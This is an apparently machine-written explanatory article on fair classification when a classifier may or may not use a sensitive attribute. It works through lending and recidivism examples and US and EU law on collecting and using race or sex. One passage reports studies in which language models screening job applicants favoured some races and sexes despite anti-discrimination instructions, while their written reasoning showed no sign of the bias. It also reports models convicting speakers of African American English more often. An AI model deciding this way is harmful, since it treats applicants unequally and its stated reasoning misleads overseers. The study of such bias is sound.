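# Attribute-aware and attribute-blind fair classification

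## What the classifier may see, in training and when it decides

Fair classification is the part of machine learning that deals with how classifiers' decisions differ between groups of people. A classifier is a rule that takes what an organisation knows about a person and returns a yes or a no, for example on a loan or a job interview. Developers fit the rule to records of people whose outcomes they already know (training), then apply it to new people whose outcomes nobody knows yet (test time). A rule fitted only for accuracy often accepts one group far more often than another.

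A developer can narrow such a gap in many ways, but the available methods depend largely on whether the classifier receives each person's sensitive attribute (a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which it is legally or morally suspect to base decisions) at test time. An attribute-aware classifier receives it as an input, while an attribute-blind classifier decides from the other features alone, even if its developers used the attribute in training. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*. Other recent theorists do too, though their terms vary. Hou and Zhang (2024), for example, use "group-aware" and "group-blind" in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*.

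### Scores, thresholds and a population of borrowers

X stands for a person's ordinary features, A for the sensitive attribute and Y for the true outcome. In lending, for example, Y is 1 if the person would repay the loan and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, there are only two groups, and A is 1 for the group that an uncorrected classifier favours and 0 for the other. The decision is Ŷ, where 1 means acceptance.

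Most classifiers reach Ŷ by computing a score and accepting everyone whose score is above a threshold t. The best possible score is η, the probability of a good outcome given the inputs. This is η(x) = P(Y=1 | X=x) for an attribute-blind classifier and η(x,a) = P(Y=1 | X=x, A=a) for an attribute-aware one. A threshold of 1/2 gives the fewest errors, since accepting someone whose η is above 1/2 is right more often than wrong. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the best threshold changes. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, weight a wrongful acceptance by c and a wrongful refusal by 1 − c, which makes c the best threshold. A rule may also accept a random 40% of the people at some score and refuse the rest.

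Suppose a lender has 3,000 applicants, 1,500 from each group. Apart from A, the lender knows only how much each applicant has saved and whether they live in the north or the south.

| Savings | Chance of repaying | Group 1, north | Group 1, south | Group 0, north | Group 0, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 600 | 150 | 60 | 240 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 360 | 90 | 90 | 360 |
| Low | 0.3 | 240 | 60 | 150 | 600 |

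Group 1 has 750 people with high savings, 450 with middle savings and 300 with low savings, while group 0 has 300, 450 and 750 respectively. The chance of repaying depends only on savings, so people with the same savings are equally good risks in either group. Once the lender knows a person's savings, region doesn't help predict repayment, but it is closely related to group. At every savings level, 80% of group 1 live in the north, compared with 20% of group 0.

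The most accurate rule accepts the high and middle savers, whose η is above one half, and rejects the low savers. It makes 780 errors in 3,000, for 74% accuracy: 105 high savers and 360 middle savers who default, and 315 low savers who would have repaid. The rule accepts 80% of group 1 (1,200 people) and 50% of group 0 (750 people). Giving the lender A as an extra input changes none of this, because η(x,a) and η(x) are equal for every applicant. The gap also remains if the lender is stricter. With c above 0.6, the rule rejects the middle savers too, and the acceptance rates become 50% for group 1 and 20% for group 0.

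### Three criteria

Demographic parity asks for equal rates of positive decisions in each group:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=0).

The lender misses it by 30 percentage points. Some authors prefer a ratio to a difference, and here the ratio is 50/80, or 0.625. Menon and Williamson trace the ratio to the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and 0.625 is well below the rule's 0.8.

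Equal opportunity looks only at people whose true outcome is positive. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced it, and in lending it means that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=1).

On average, group 1 contains 1,035 people who would repay, and 945 of them get a loan (91%). Group 0 contains 765, and 540 of them get one (71%). The rule applies the same cut-off to everybody but still fails, because creditworthy people in group 0 are much more likely to be low savers whom the rule turns away.

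Equalized odds, from the same paper, requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, so people who would default must also have the same chance of acceptance in both groups. The lender accepts 55% of future defaulters in group 1 and 29% in group 0, so it fails this criterion too.

These criteria can conflict. A lender with perfect foresight, who accepts exactly the people who will repay, would accept 69% of group 1 and 51% of group 0, which violates demographic parity but satisfies the other two criteria. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity. They also point out that an organisation can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. But their argument assumes that Y is a decent record of what people deserve. If past mistreatment has shaped the outcomes,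 predicting them perfectly is less clearly fair.

Checking any of the three requires knowing A for at least a sample of people, even if the classifier never uses A.

### Predicting with the attribute and correcting with it

An attribute-aware classifier can use A in two places, and a lot of confusion comes from running them together. Write the rule as

accept if s(x,a) > t_a,

where s is the score and t_a is a threshold that may depend on the group. The a inside the score is there for prediction. It helps when the same features go with different outcomes in different groups, so that η(x,a) differs from η(x). The a on the threshold is there for correction. It adds nothing to what anyone knows about the person's prospects; it shifts the decision so that the groups come out closer together.

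A classifier can use A to compute a score without using it to set the cut-off, and vice versa. Hardt and colleagues take a finished score, which may have ignored A, and apply a different cut-off to each group. To decide about a new person, their method needs only the score and A, and the result counts as attribute-aware even if the score is not. Conversely, a hospital might include sex in a risk score because it improves the prediction, but apply the same cut-off to everyone. In the best attribute-aware rule that Song and colleagues derive for demographic parity, A appears both in η(x,a) and in a separate adjustment for group.

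For the lender, A is worthless for prediction, since repayment depends on savings alone. Any benefit from knowing A must therefore come from correction.

### Who holds the attribute, and when

An organisation may have the attribute in training and at test time, in training only, only as an estimate, or never.

Having the sensitive attribute both in training and at decision time leaves the most options open, including separate cut-offs for each group. Many published methods assume this access without saying so. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* that many post-processing techniques, which adjust a trained model's outputs without changing its training, require the attribute and so are poorly suited to systems that lack it at decision time.

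A developer who has A only in the training records can still use it during training. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods "disparate learning processes". The learning procedure takes in X, Y and A for many past people and produces a function of X alone. One such method trains the classifier both to predict Y accurately and to make decisions from which A is hard to guess. The finished rule is then influenced by A without taking it as an input. A less demanding version, described in *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), requires the attribute only for a validation set, a smaller, separate set of records used to guide training.

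When A is not recorded, developers can sometimes estimate it from a proxy, a feature or combination of features that partly predicts it. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of fairness methods for missing demographic data, describe developers who train a separate model to guess an attribute such as gender and then apply the usual criteria to the guesses. They warn that a weak proxy can make a gap look bigger or smaller than it is. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) uses a less direct method, in which a statistical model sorts people into hidden classes and the probability of belonging to each class stands in for the attribute. Estimates also make it harder to separate attribute-aware rules from attribute-blind ones. If the lender guesses "group 1" for everyone in the north and sets cut-offs by the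 guess, its rule is formally a function of X, and so attribute-blind, but the lender is trying to act on A.

A developer with neither records nor an estimate of the sensitive attribute has to look for unfairness without knowing who belongs to which group. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) measures how much a model's accuracy varies across the values of other, non-sensitive attributes, then trains the model to be fair on the ones with the widest variation. The correction carries over to the sensitive attribute if those attributes are correlated with it, but nobody can confirm that they are without data on the sensitive attribute.

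Real data often falls between these cases. Wang and colleagues sort the methods in their survey by whether demographic information is missing for everyone or only for some people.

An organisation may decide without A because it doesn't have it, or because it has A but a law or contract forbids using it. The rule is a function of X in both cases, so a theorem about attribute-blind classifiers applies to both. But a lender that holds A in a separate file can compute the 80% and the 50%, see the gap, retrain, and check again, while a lender without A can't tell whether there is a gap. The remedies also differ, since permission to use A would be enough for the first lender, while the second would have to start collecting it.

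### Names that mislead

The vocabulary in this field is unkind to newcomers. The best-known title in it is probably *Fairness Through Awareness*, and the awareness in question has nothing to do with attribute-aware classifiers. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a measure of similarity: a distance d(x,y) between any two people, small if they are alike for the task at hand. Their classifier M gives each person a probability for each outcome, and the requirement is

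D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x,y),

where D is a distance between two sets of probabilities. People who are close together must get nearly the same chances. "Awareness" refers to knowing this distance, which the authors imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply. They note that one can check the condition even when the distance draws on data the classifier lacks, so an attribute-blind classifier can satisfy it.

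Hardt and colleagues call a property of a classifier "oblivious" if one can verify it from Y, A and Ŷ alone, without examining the features X or the classifier's inner workings. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds are all oblivious. Testing such a property requires A but not X, which is nearly the reverse of how an attribute-blind classifier works, even though "oblivious" sounds like a synonym for "blind".

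"Fairness-aware" learning means only learning with some concern for fairness. Menon and Williamson use the phrase for classifiers that take X alone. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) also use it in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, and state that X may or may not include the sensitive features. The hidden-class method in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* is also "fairness-aware", even though the attribute is unobserved in its setting.

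Unawareness means leaving the attribute out and doing nothing else about differences between groups. A classifier that uses A in training to address those differences but decides without it is therefore blind but not unaware. Unawareness is also called "fairness through unawareness" or "fairness through blindness". Wang and colleagues call it "fairness under unawareness" in their survey, and use the term only when the attribute is left out deliberately, not when the data is missing.

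### Why leaving the attribute out does not give parity

Unawareness is a very easy definition of fairness to meet. As *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states it, an algorithm is fair if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes. Every rule whose inputs exclude those attributes therefore passes, including the lender's, which has acceptance rates of 80% and 50%.

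Lipton and colleagues call the formal use of group membership in a decision "treatment disparity" and a difference in outcomes between groups "impact disparity". The lender has no treatment disparity but a large impact disparity. The gap arises because savings predict repayment and the two groups have different savings, so any rule that rewards savings will favour group 1, even without a hidden trace of A in the data. Leaving A out guarantees demographic parity for every possible rule only if X is statistically independent of A, which is rare for features about people's lives.

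When A does help to predict Y, or when someone wants to discriminate, a gap can arise in a second way. Other features often encode the attribute redundantly, so one can work out A, or something near it, from X. Region alone identifies an applicant's group 80% of the time. A lender who accepted the north and refused the south would accept 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 without using group in the rule, which would be only 55% accurate. Dwork and colleagues list redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, as a well-known form of discrimination by redundant encoding.

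Many features can together encode a protected attribute even if each one reveals little. A website might record many habits of its visitors, each normally distributed within two equally large groups whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the habits are independent within each group, the best guess at a visitor's group from one habit is right 54% of the time. With n habits, the accuracy is Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, which gives 84% for 100 habits and 98% for 400. Real habits are correlated, so accuracy grows more slowly, but online histories are long. Dwork and colleagues cite a study, which they call somewhat informal, that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting his own entry would not have hidden much.

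Lipton and colleagues take the idea to its limit. Suppose the features determine the attribute exactly, so that A = g(X) for some known function g. Then for any attribute-aware rule f(x,a) there is a rule

f̃(x) = f(x, g(x))

that takes only X and makes the same decision about every person. They concede that such perfect redundancy is unlikely, and say that partial redundancy is commonplace wherever discrimination is a worry. The limiting case matters most for anyone who treats the list of inputs as a safeguard. Huang, Tang and Chang (2024), in *AdapFair*, write that disparate treatment, the legal counterpart of treatment disparity, is easy to avoid by excluding sensitive attributes from the input data. On Lipton and colleagues' view f̃ ought to be no less suspect in law than f, since an applicant whom f refuses because of her group gets the same refusal from f̃.

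## Why a deployed system may lack the attribute or be barred from using it

### Lenders that may not ask

An American lender with the 3,000 applicants described above would probably not know who belonged to which group, because federal law generally forbids it to ask. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a lender that learns these things anyway may not consider them "in any aspect of a credit transaction", and may not hold an applicant's refusal to disclose them against her. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B for most lenders, amended it in 2026, but none of the changes the agency lists affects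 either ban. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*, part of the official commentary, explains that one section governs what information a lender may gather and another governs how it may use the information it has.

Mortgages are the big exception, because Regulation C, which implements the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, generally requires covered lenders to collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. A bank may therefore have A on file for its mortgage applicants but not for its credit-card applicants, even when they are the same people. It can compare mortgage acceptance rates across racial groups directly, but to do the same for cards it first has to estimate race, usually from names and addresses. It is not allowed to use race to decide either kind of application.

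Regulation B lets a lender ask about race or sex for a self-test, a check on its own compliance with ECOA, if it tells applicants that they don't have to answer. It also lets the lender use age in a statistically sound credit score, as long as the score doesn't penalize applicants for being 62 or over. So a credit model can be attribute-aware for age but must be attribute-blind for race.

Until 2026, lenders could also use race or sex openly in special purpose credit programs, which offer loans to people who share some characteristic and would otherwise struggle to get credit. A lender running one could ask about race to check who was eligible. The CFPB's Regulation B page, *12 CFR Part 1002*, summarises a rule of April 22, 2026 that bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex as the shared characteristic. The rule also places extra requirements on for-profit lenders that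 want to run any such program.

### European data protection and its exception for bias

In the European Union the obstacle is data protection law, which applies in every industry. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists these as data about a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, genes, health, and sex life or orientation, plus biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European bank can compare its approval rates for men and women under the ordinary rules for personal data, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups. Explicit consent is one exception, but it must be freely given, which is hard to show when the organisation asking for it also decides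 on the loan.

An organisation therefore must not discriminate by ethnicity, but can't easily collect the data it needs to check whether it does. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines the EU's first answer to this conflict, Article 10(5) of the AI Act. It allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, which include hiring tools, to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias.

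The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader permission in a new Article 4a, in force since July 27, 2026 according to the IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 10(5) covered only the providers of high-risk systems, while Article 4a also covers the organisations that deploy those systems and the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble mentions tools that score applications for public permits or licences, and a city that buys such a tool can now rely on Article 4a to test it for ethnic bias.

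The permission is wider than it was, but no easier to meet. The European Commission had proposed to allow processing that was merely "necessary". In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping it to what is strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text does. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) credits the stricter wording to the Council and the Parliament. An organisation must also meet six conditions:

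- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
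- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions suit training and auditing much better than making decisions about applicants. Separate cut-offs for each ethnic group would require every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system ran, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data once the bias is gone. The ban on sharing also makes it harder to have an outside auditor examine the raw records.

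Providers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias under another part of the AI Act, not Article 4a, but the Omnibus postponed it. According to Cuatrecasas, it will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products. A separate omnibus on data law is still a proposal. EU member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes it as opening up personal data for AI training at the expense of data protection.

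### Data on file that a decision may not use

Many organisations hold the attribute. An employer knows the sex of its staff, and a university may have asked every applicant about race. But the law on disparate treatment stops them from using it. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic.

The law can forbid using an attribute even when it improves the prediction. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power used to require female employees to pay about 15% more into the pension fund than male employees, because women live longer on average and so draw more. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work. The Court accepted the statistics but held that Title VII protects individuals,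 and many women die earlier than the average man. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for insurance in 2011, in the *Test-Achats* case. Since December 2012, European insurers have had to ignore sex when they set premiums for new customers, though they can still record it.

Both of those cases concern prediction, but US law also restricts correction. During the 1980s, many public employment offices in the United States gave jobseekers a general aptitude test and converted each raw score to a percentile among people of the same racial group. Two people with the same percentile could have quite different raw scores, so ranking everyone by percentile had much the same effect as a separate cut-off for each group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour,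 religion, sex or national origin. That rules out Hardt and colleagues' group-specific thresholds for American hiring tests, at least for those attributes, which don't include age.

The same Act also wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so an employer can be liable for a hiring practice that unintentionally shuts out one group. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* describes a three-step test. The person suing must first show that a particular practice produces a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Finding that alternative means comparing how candidate rules treat each group, which requires A during development. The deployed rule, however, can't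 use a different cut-off for each group. An employer subject to both constraints therefore has good reason to want a classifier that is tuned using A but doesn't use it to make decisions.

It was already unclear in 2009 how far an employer may go to close a gap between groups. The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because they would have left no Black candidate eligible for immediate promotion. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that using them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

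Universities lost most of their remaining freedom to consider race in admissions in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, provided it judges her as an individual. The Common App, an application form shared by many American colleges, responded by letting colleges hide the answer to its question about race from the people who read applications. A college that does this still has the attribute in its database for later statistics, but its readers cannot see it when they assess applicants.

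### American law since April 2025

Disparate-impact liability gives American organisations a legal reason to measure unintended gaps between groups, but the federal government has been withdrawing from it since April 2025. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) quotes Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible and told agencies to give such cases low priority.

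The order could not repeal a statute, so its effect has depended on how much of each field's law rests on agency rules. It has had the most effect on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations on December 10, 2025, and the Department of Transportation later did the same. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens can't sue under such regulations, so nobody can now enforce disparate-impact liability under Title VI against an organisation that only those two departments fund.

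In credit, the CFPB proposed in November 2025 to drop disparate impact from Regulation B, which had an "effects test" under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results alone. The CFPB received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The new rule deletes the test and states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. It took effect on July 21, 2026 (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission, which also polices lending, stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

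Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers had sued over the CFPB rule on October 29. They challenge the rule for ending disparate impact, limiting special purpose programs and narrowing the ban on discouraging people from applying. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the case as the second suit against the rule.

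Employment law is harder to change this way because disparate impact is in the text of Title VII. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised on June 9 that the disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets them. Under its opinion, an employer's selection procedures would be presumed job-related, and the employer would be liable only for those with "no plausible job-relatedness", according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Former agency leaders reply that the opinion contradicts both Title VII and Supreme Court precedent, and that it relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, so a rejected applicant can still sue.

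The EEOC also plans to withdraw its guidelines on employee selection, the source of the 80% rule. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Another EEOC proposal would end employers' regular demographic reports, which Seyfarth Shaw calls the federal government's most comprehensive source of demographic information on American workforces.

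None of this makes it easier to use race in a decision, because the bans on disparate treatment all remain and the CFPB's new rule on special purpose programs adds to them. But the reason to collect the attribute has weakened. A lender that never measures its 30-point gap now has less to fear from federal agencies than it did in 2024. If it measures the gap and corrects it, it may have to show that the correction isn't itself discrimination.

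### Answers that stay out of the decision

An organisation that is allowed to ask about the attribute usually can't require an answer. Many American job applications end with a voluntary questionnaire on race and sex, and employers commonly keep the answers from the people who make hiring decisions.

In 2010 Congress wrote that separation into the law on small-business lending. It told lenders to collect data on applications from small businesses, including whether women or members of minorities own them, though applicants may refuse to answer. The same statute requires lenders, where feasible, to keep the answers from anyone involved in deciding on the loan. Lenders must comply with the CFPB's current version of the rules by January 1, 2028. A lender that follows them will have A for some past applicants, but not for applicants whose loans are still being decided.

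The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose the lender with acceptance rates of 80% for group 1 and 50% for group 0 surveys every applicant after the decision. In both groups, 60% of accepted applicants and 20% of refused applicants reply. The lender hears from 720 accepted and 60 refused applicants in group 1, an apparent acceptance rate of 92%, and from 450 accepted and 150 refused applicants in group 0, an apparent rate of 75%. The gap appears to be 17 points instead of 30, even though everyone answered truthfully and applicants who received the same decision were equally likely to reply in either group.

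If R = 1 marks the people who reply, the rate the lender observes in group a is

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, R=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) × P(R=1 | Ŷ=1, A=a) / P(R=1 | A=a).

The last fraction compares the response rate of accepted applicants with that of the whole group. It equals 1 when replying does not depend on the decision. The survey then gives the right acceptance rates, apart from sampling error, even if one group replies half as often as the other. A response rate that depends on the decision is therefore a bigger problem than a low response rate. Asking before the decision helps, though people with weak applications may still be more reluctant to answer.

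Under American mortgage rules, when someone applies in person and declines to give their race, ethnicity or sex, the loan officer has traditionally had to record it based on the applicant's appearance or surname. The data then contain the officer's guess.

### Organisations that choose not to ask

Many developers lack the attribute because their company never collected it. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major technology companies, then surveyed 267 more machine learning practitioners. Practitioners often had no demographic data about individuals, even though most auditing methods assume it is available. Some teams had tried using coarser information instead, such as the demographic make-up of a neighbourhood. This can show that a product works badly in some neighbourhoods,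 but not which residents it works badly for.

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) investigated the reasons in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* by interviewing 38 practitioners and other professionals who worked on algorithmic fairness or close to it. Some had no personal data, while others were legally required to collect demographic data and use it to test for discrimination. Between those extremes, people struggled with how to weigh privacy against fairness, what would count as meaningful consent, and whether a private company should be inferring someone's race at all. The paper doesn't conclude that companies should simply collect more demographic data.

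Neither sample was random, and people who agree to talk about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these obstacles exist but weak evidence of how common they are. They also predate the changes in American law, which have given companies' lawyers a new concern. Records that show a gap have always been useful to someone suing over it, but records of a deliberate attempt to close the gap could now also help someone suing over that attempt.

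Companies also fear losing customers' trust. A customer who sees a question about ethnicity on a booking form cannot tell whether the company wants to prevent discrimination or practise it. In 2020, Airbnb set out to measure whether hosts in the United States turned away guests of some races more often than others. Instead of asking guests their race, it had an outside partner judge from first names and profile photographs what race a host would be likely to perceive, and it kept the results separate from people's accounts. Perceived race may even be a better variable than self-reported race for this purpose, since a host who discriminates acts on the race she perceives.

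### Categories that change or do not fit

Every formula so far has assumed that each person has a fixed value of A. Liebler, Porter and colleagues (2017), in *America's Churning Races*, matched the 2000 and 2010 US census records of 162 million people and found that 9.8 million, about 6%, had a different race or Hispanic origin in the second census. Some of these changes come from clerical errors or from a relative filling in the form. But a person of mixed descent can truthfully give different answers in different years, and a bank that trained its model on her first answer would then treat her as a member of a group she no longer names.

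The list of categories also changes. In 2024 the US government added "Middle Eastern or North African" to its standard categories for race and ethnicity. Before that, its definition of "White" had covered people with origins in the Middle East and North Africa, so older records can't show how a classifier treated this group. The CFPB's May 2026 revision of its small-business lending rule instead drops the finer categories within race and ethnicity, along with a question about whether the business has LGBTQIA+ owners. A lender that collects only what the rule requires will be able to check how it treats Asian owners as a whole, but not whether it treats Vietnamese owners worse than Chinese ones.

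An audit can leave out people who chose two categories or none for A and still give results for everyone else, but a decision rule with a separate threshold for each group has to cover every applicant. Someone must assign a non-binary applicant the men's threshold, the women's or a new one, and a new threshold for a small group would be based on very few records.

### When no field records the attribute

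In every case so far, the developer wants A but can't obtain it or can't use it. A system that processes text or images may instead receive A without anyone intending to supply it. The name on a CV or the dialect of a covering letter can reveal A, and so can medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans in which human experts can't see it.

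Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested what language models do with such cues when they screen job candidates. They compared interview rates between candidates of different races and sexes, which the models could infer from the application. The models included several open ones and commercial ones such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove any bias. But when they added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% despite the instruction. Cues as subtle as the candidate's college were enough to produce a bias, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of it.

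In all the models, the bias favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found the reverse for race in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, where an older type of model, which ranks CVs by how closely they match a job description, favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests. An employer evidently can't assume it knows which group a model will favour. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so the figures may not hold for current ones, though CVs still include names that can signal race and gender.

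Deleting names still leaves colleges, which can also indicate race. Dialect is even harder to remove because it appears throughout a person's writing. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, asked language models to decide hypothetical criminal trials. The prompts didn't mention race, and the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models convicted 69% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62% of those who wrote in standardised American English.

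Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to remove the attribute inside the model. They used a small set of artificial examples to find the directions in its internal activations that track race and sex, then neutralised those directions while the model ran. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every setting and usually below 1%. The method requires labelled examples once, to find the directions, but nobody has to record a real applicant's race or sex.

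Text and images have one advantage for auditors, who can write pairs of applications that differ only in the name and check whether the decision changes. The auditors know A because they assigned it. The test shows whether the model reacts to the name, which is a narrower question than whether real groups get different results.

| Why the attribute is missing or off limits | In training | At test time | In auditing |
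|---|---|---|---|
| US lender outside mortgages, which may not ask | Estimated attribute, or methods that need no group labels | Not available | Estimates, or voluntary answers in a self-test |
| US mortgage lender, which must collect but not consider | Records exist; the law on using them in training is unsettled | Barred | Direct comparison of groups |
| EU special categories, such as ethnicity | Allowed under Article 4a if strictly necessary, with deletion afterwards | Hard to square with the duty to delete | Allowed on the same conditions, but hard to share with outsiders |
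| US employer or university that holds race or sex | Records exist; whether blind training is itself unequal treatment is in dispute | No separate cut-offs by group | Direct comparison of groups |
| Voluntary survey | Only the people who answered | Not available | Possible, but misleading if replies depend on the decision |
| Organisation that does not ask | Estimated attribute, or methods that need no group labels | Not available unless it starts asking | Estimates or neighbourhood data |
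| Categories that change or do not fit | Possible with coarse or outdated labels | No clear cut-off for people outside the categories | Cannot detect gaps within a category |
| Names, photographs or dialect that reveal it | Artificial examples can supply the labels | The model receives it whether or not anyone intends it | Paired applications that differ only in the cue |

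## Using the attribute to predict more accurately

For many features, unlike the lender's savings data, the same value is associated with different outcomes in different groups. A classifier that doesn't use A therefore makes systematic errors about each group.

### One score for two groups

Suppose a court wants to predict which defendants will reoffend. It has data from past cases on 800 men and 200 women. Half of each group has a short criminal record and half has a long one.

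| Criminal record | Men | Men who reoffend | Women | Women who reoffend | Everyone who reoffends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 400 | 30% | 100 | 15% | 27% |
| Long | 400 | 60% | 100 | 35% | 55% |

An attribute-blind model can do no better than the last column. Its 55% is right on average for people with long records, but it overstates the women's risk by 20 percentage points and understates the men's by 5. If Y=1 means staying out of trouble, the risk is 1 − η, and the pooled score is a weighted average of the two groups' scores:

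η(x) = P(A=1 | X=x) η(x,1) + P(A=0 | X=x) η(x,0).

Each group's error is therefore the difference between the groups multiplied by the *other* group's share of the people with those features. Women get the larger error because 80% of the defendants are men.

If the court labels everyone whose predicted risk is above 50% as high risk, the blind rule labels all 500 people with long records and classifies 640 of the 1,000 defendants correctly. A rule that also uses sex labels only the men with long records and classifies 670 correctly. The blind rule satisfies demographic parity here, since it labels half the men and half the women. The more accurate rule labels half the men and none of the women, so predicting more accurately can widen the gap between groups' labeling rates as well as narrow it.

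The blind score fails a test called calibration within groups. A score S passes if

P(Y=1 | S=s, A=a) = s

for every score s and both groups, which means that a 70% chance is a 70% chance whoever receives it. The ideal attribute-aware score η(x,a) always passes. The ideal blind score is calibrated for the population as a whole, but generally not within each group.

Calibration within groups is easy to achieve on its own. If 45% of men and 25% of women reoffended, a court that assigned those risks to every man and every woman would be calibrated within groups while ignoring criminal records. Calibration also conflicts with equalized odds. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect yes-or-no prediction that is equally reliable for both can't also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative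 rate in each group.

### Recidivism scores that leave out sex

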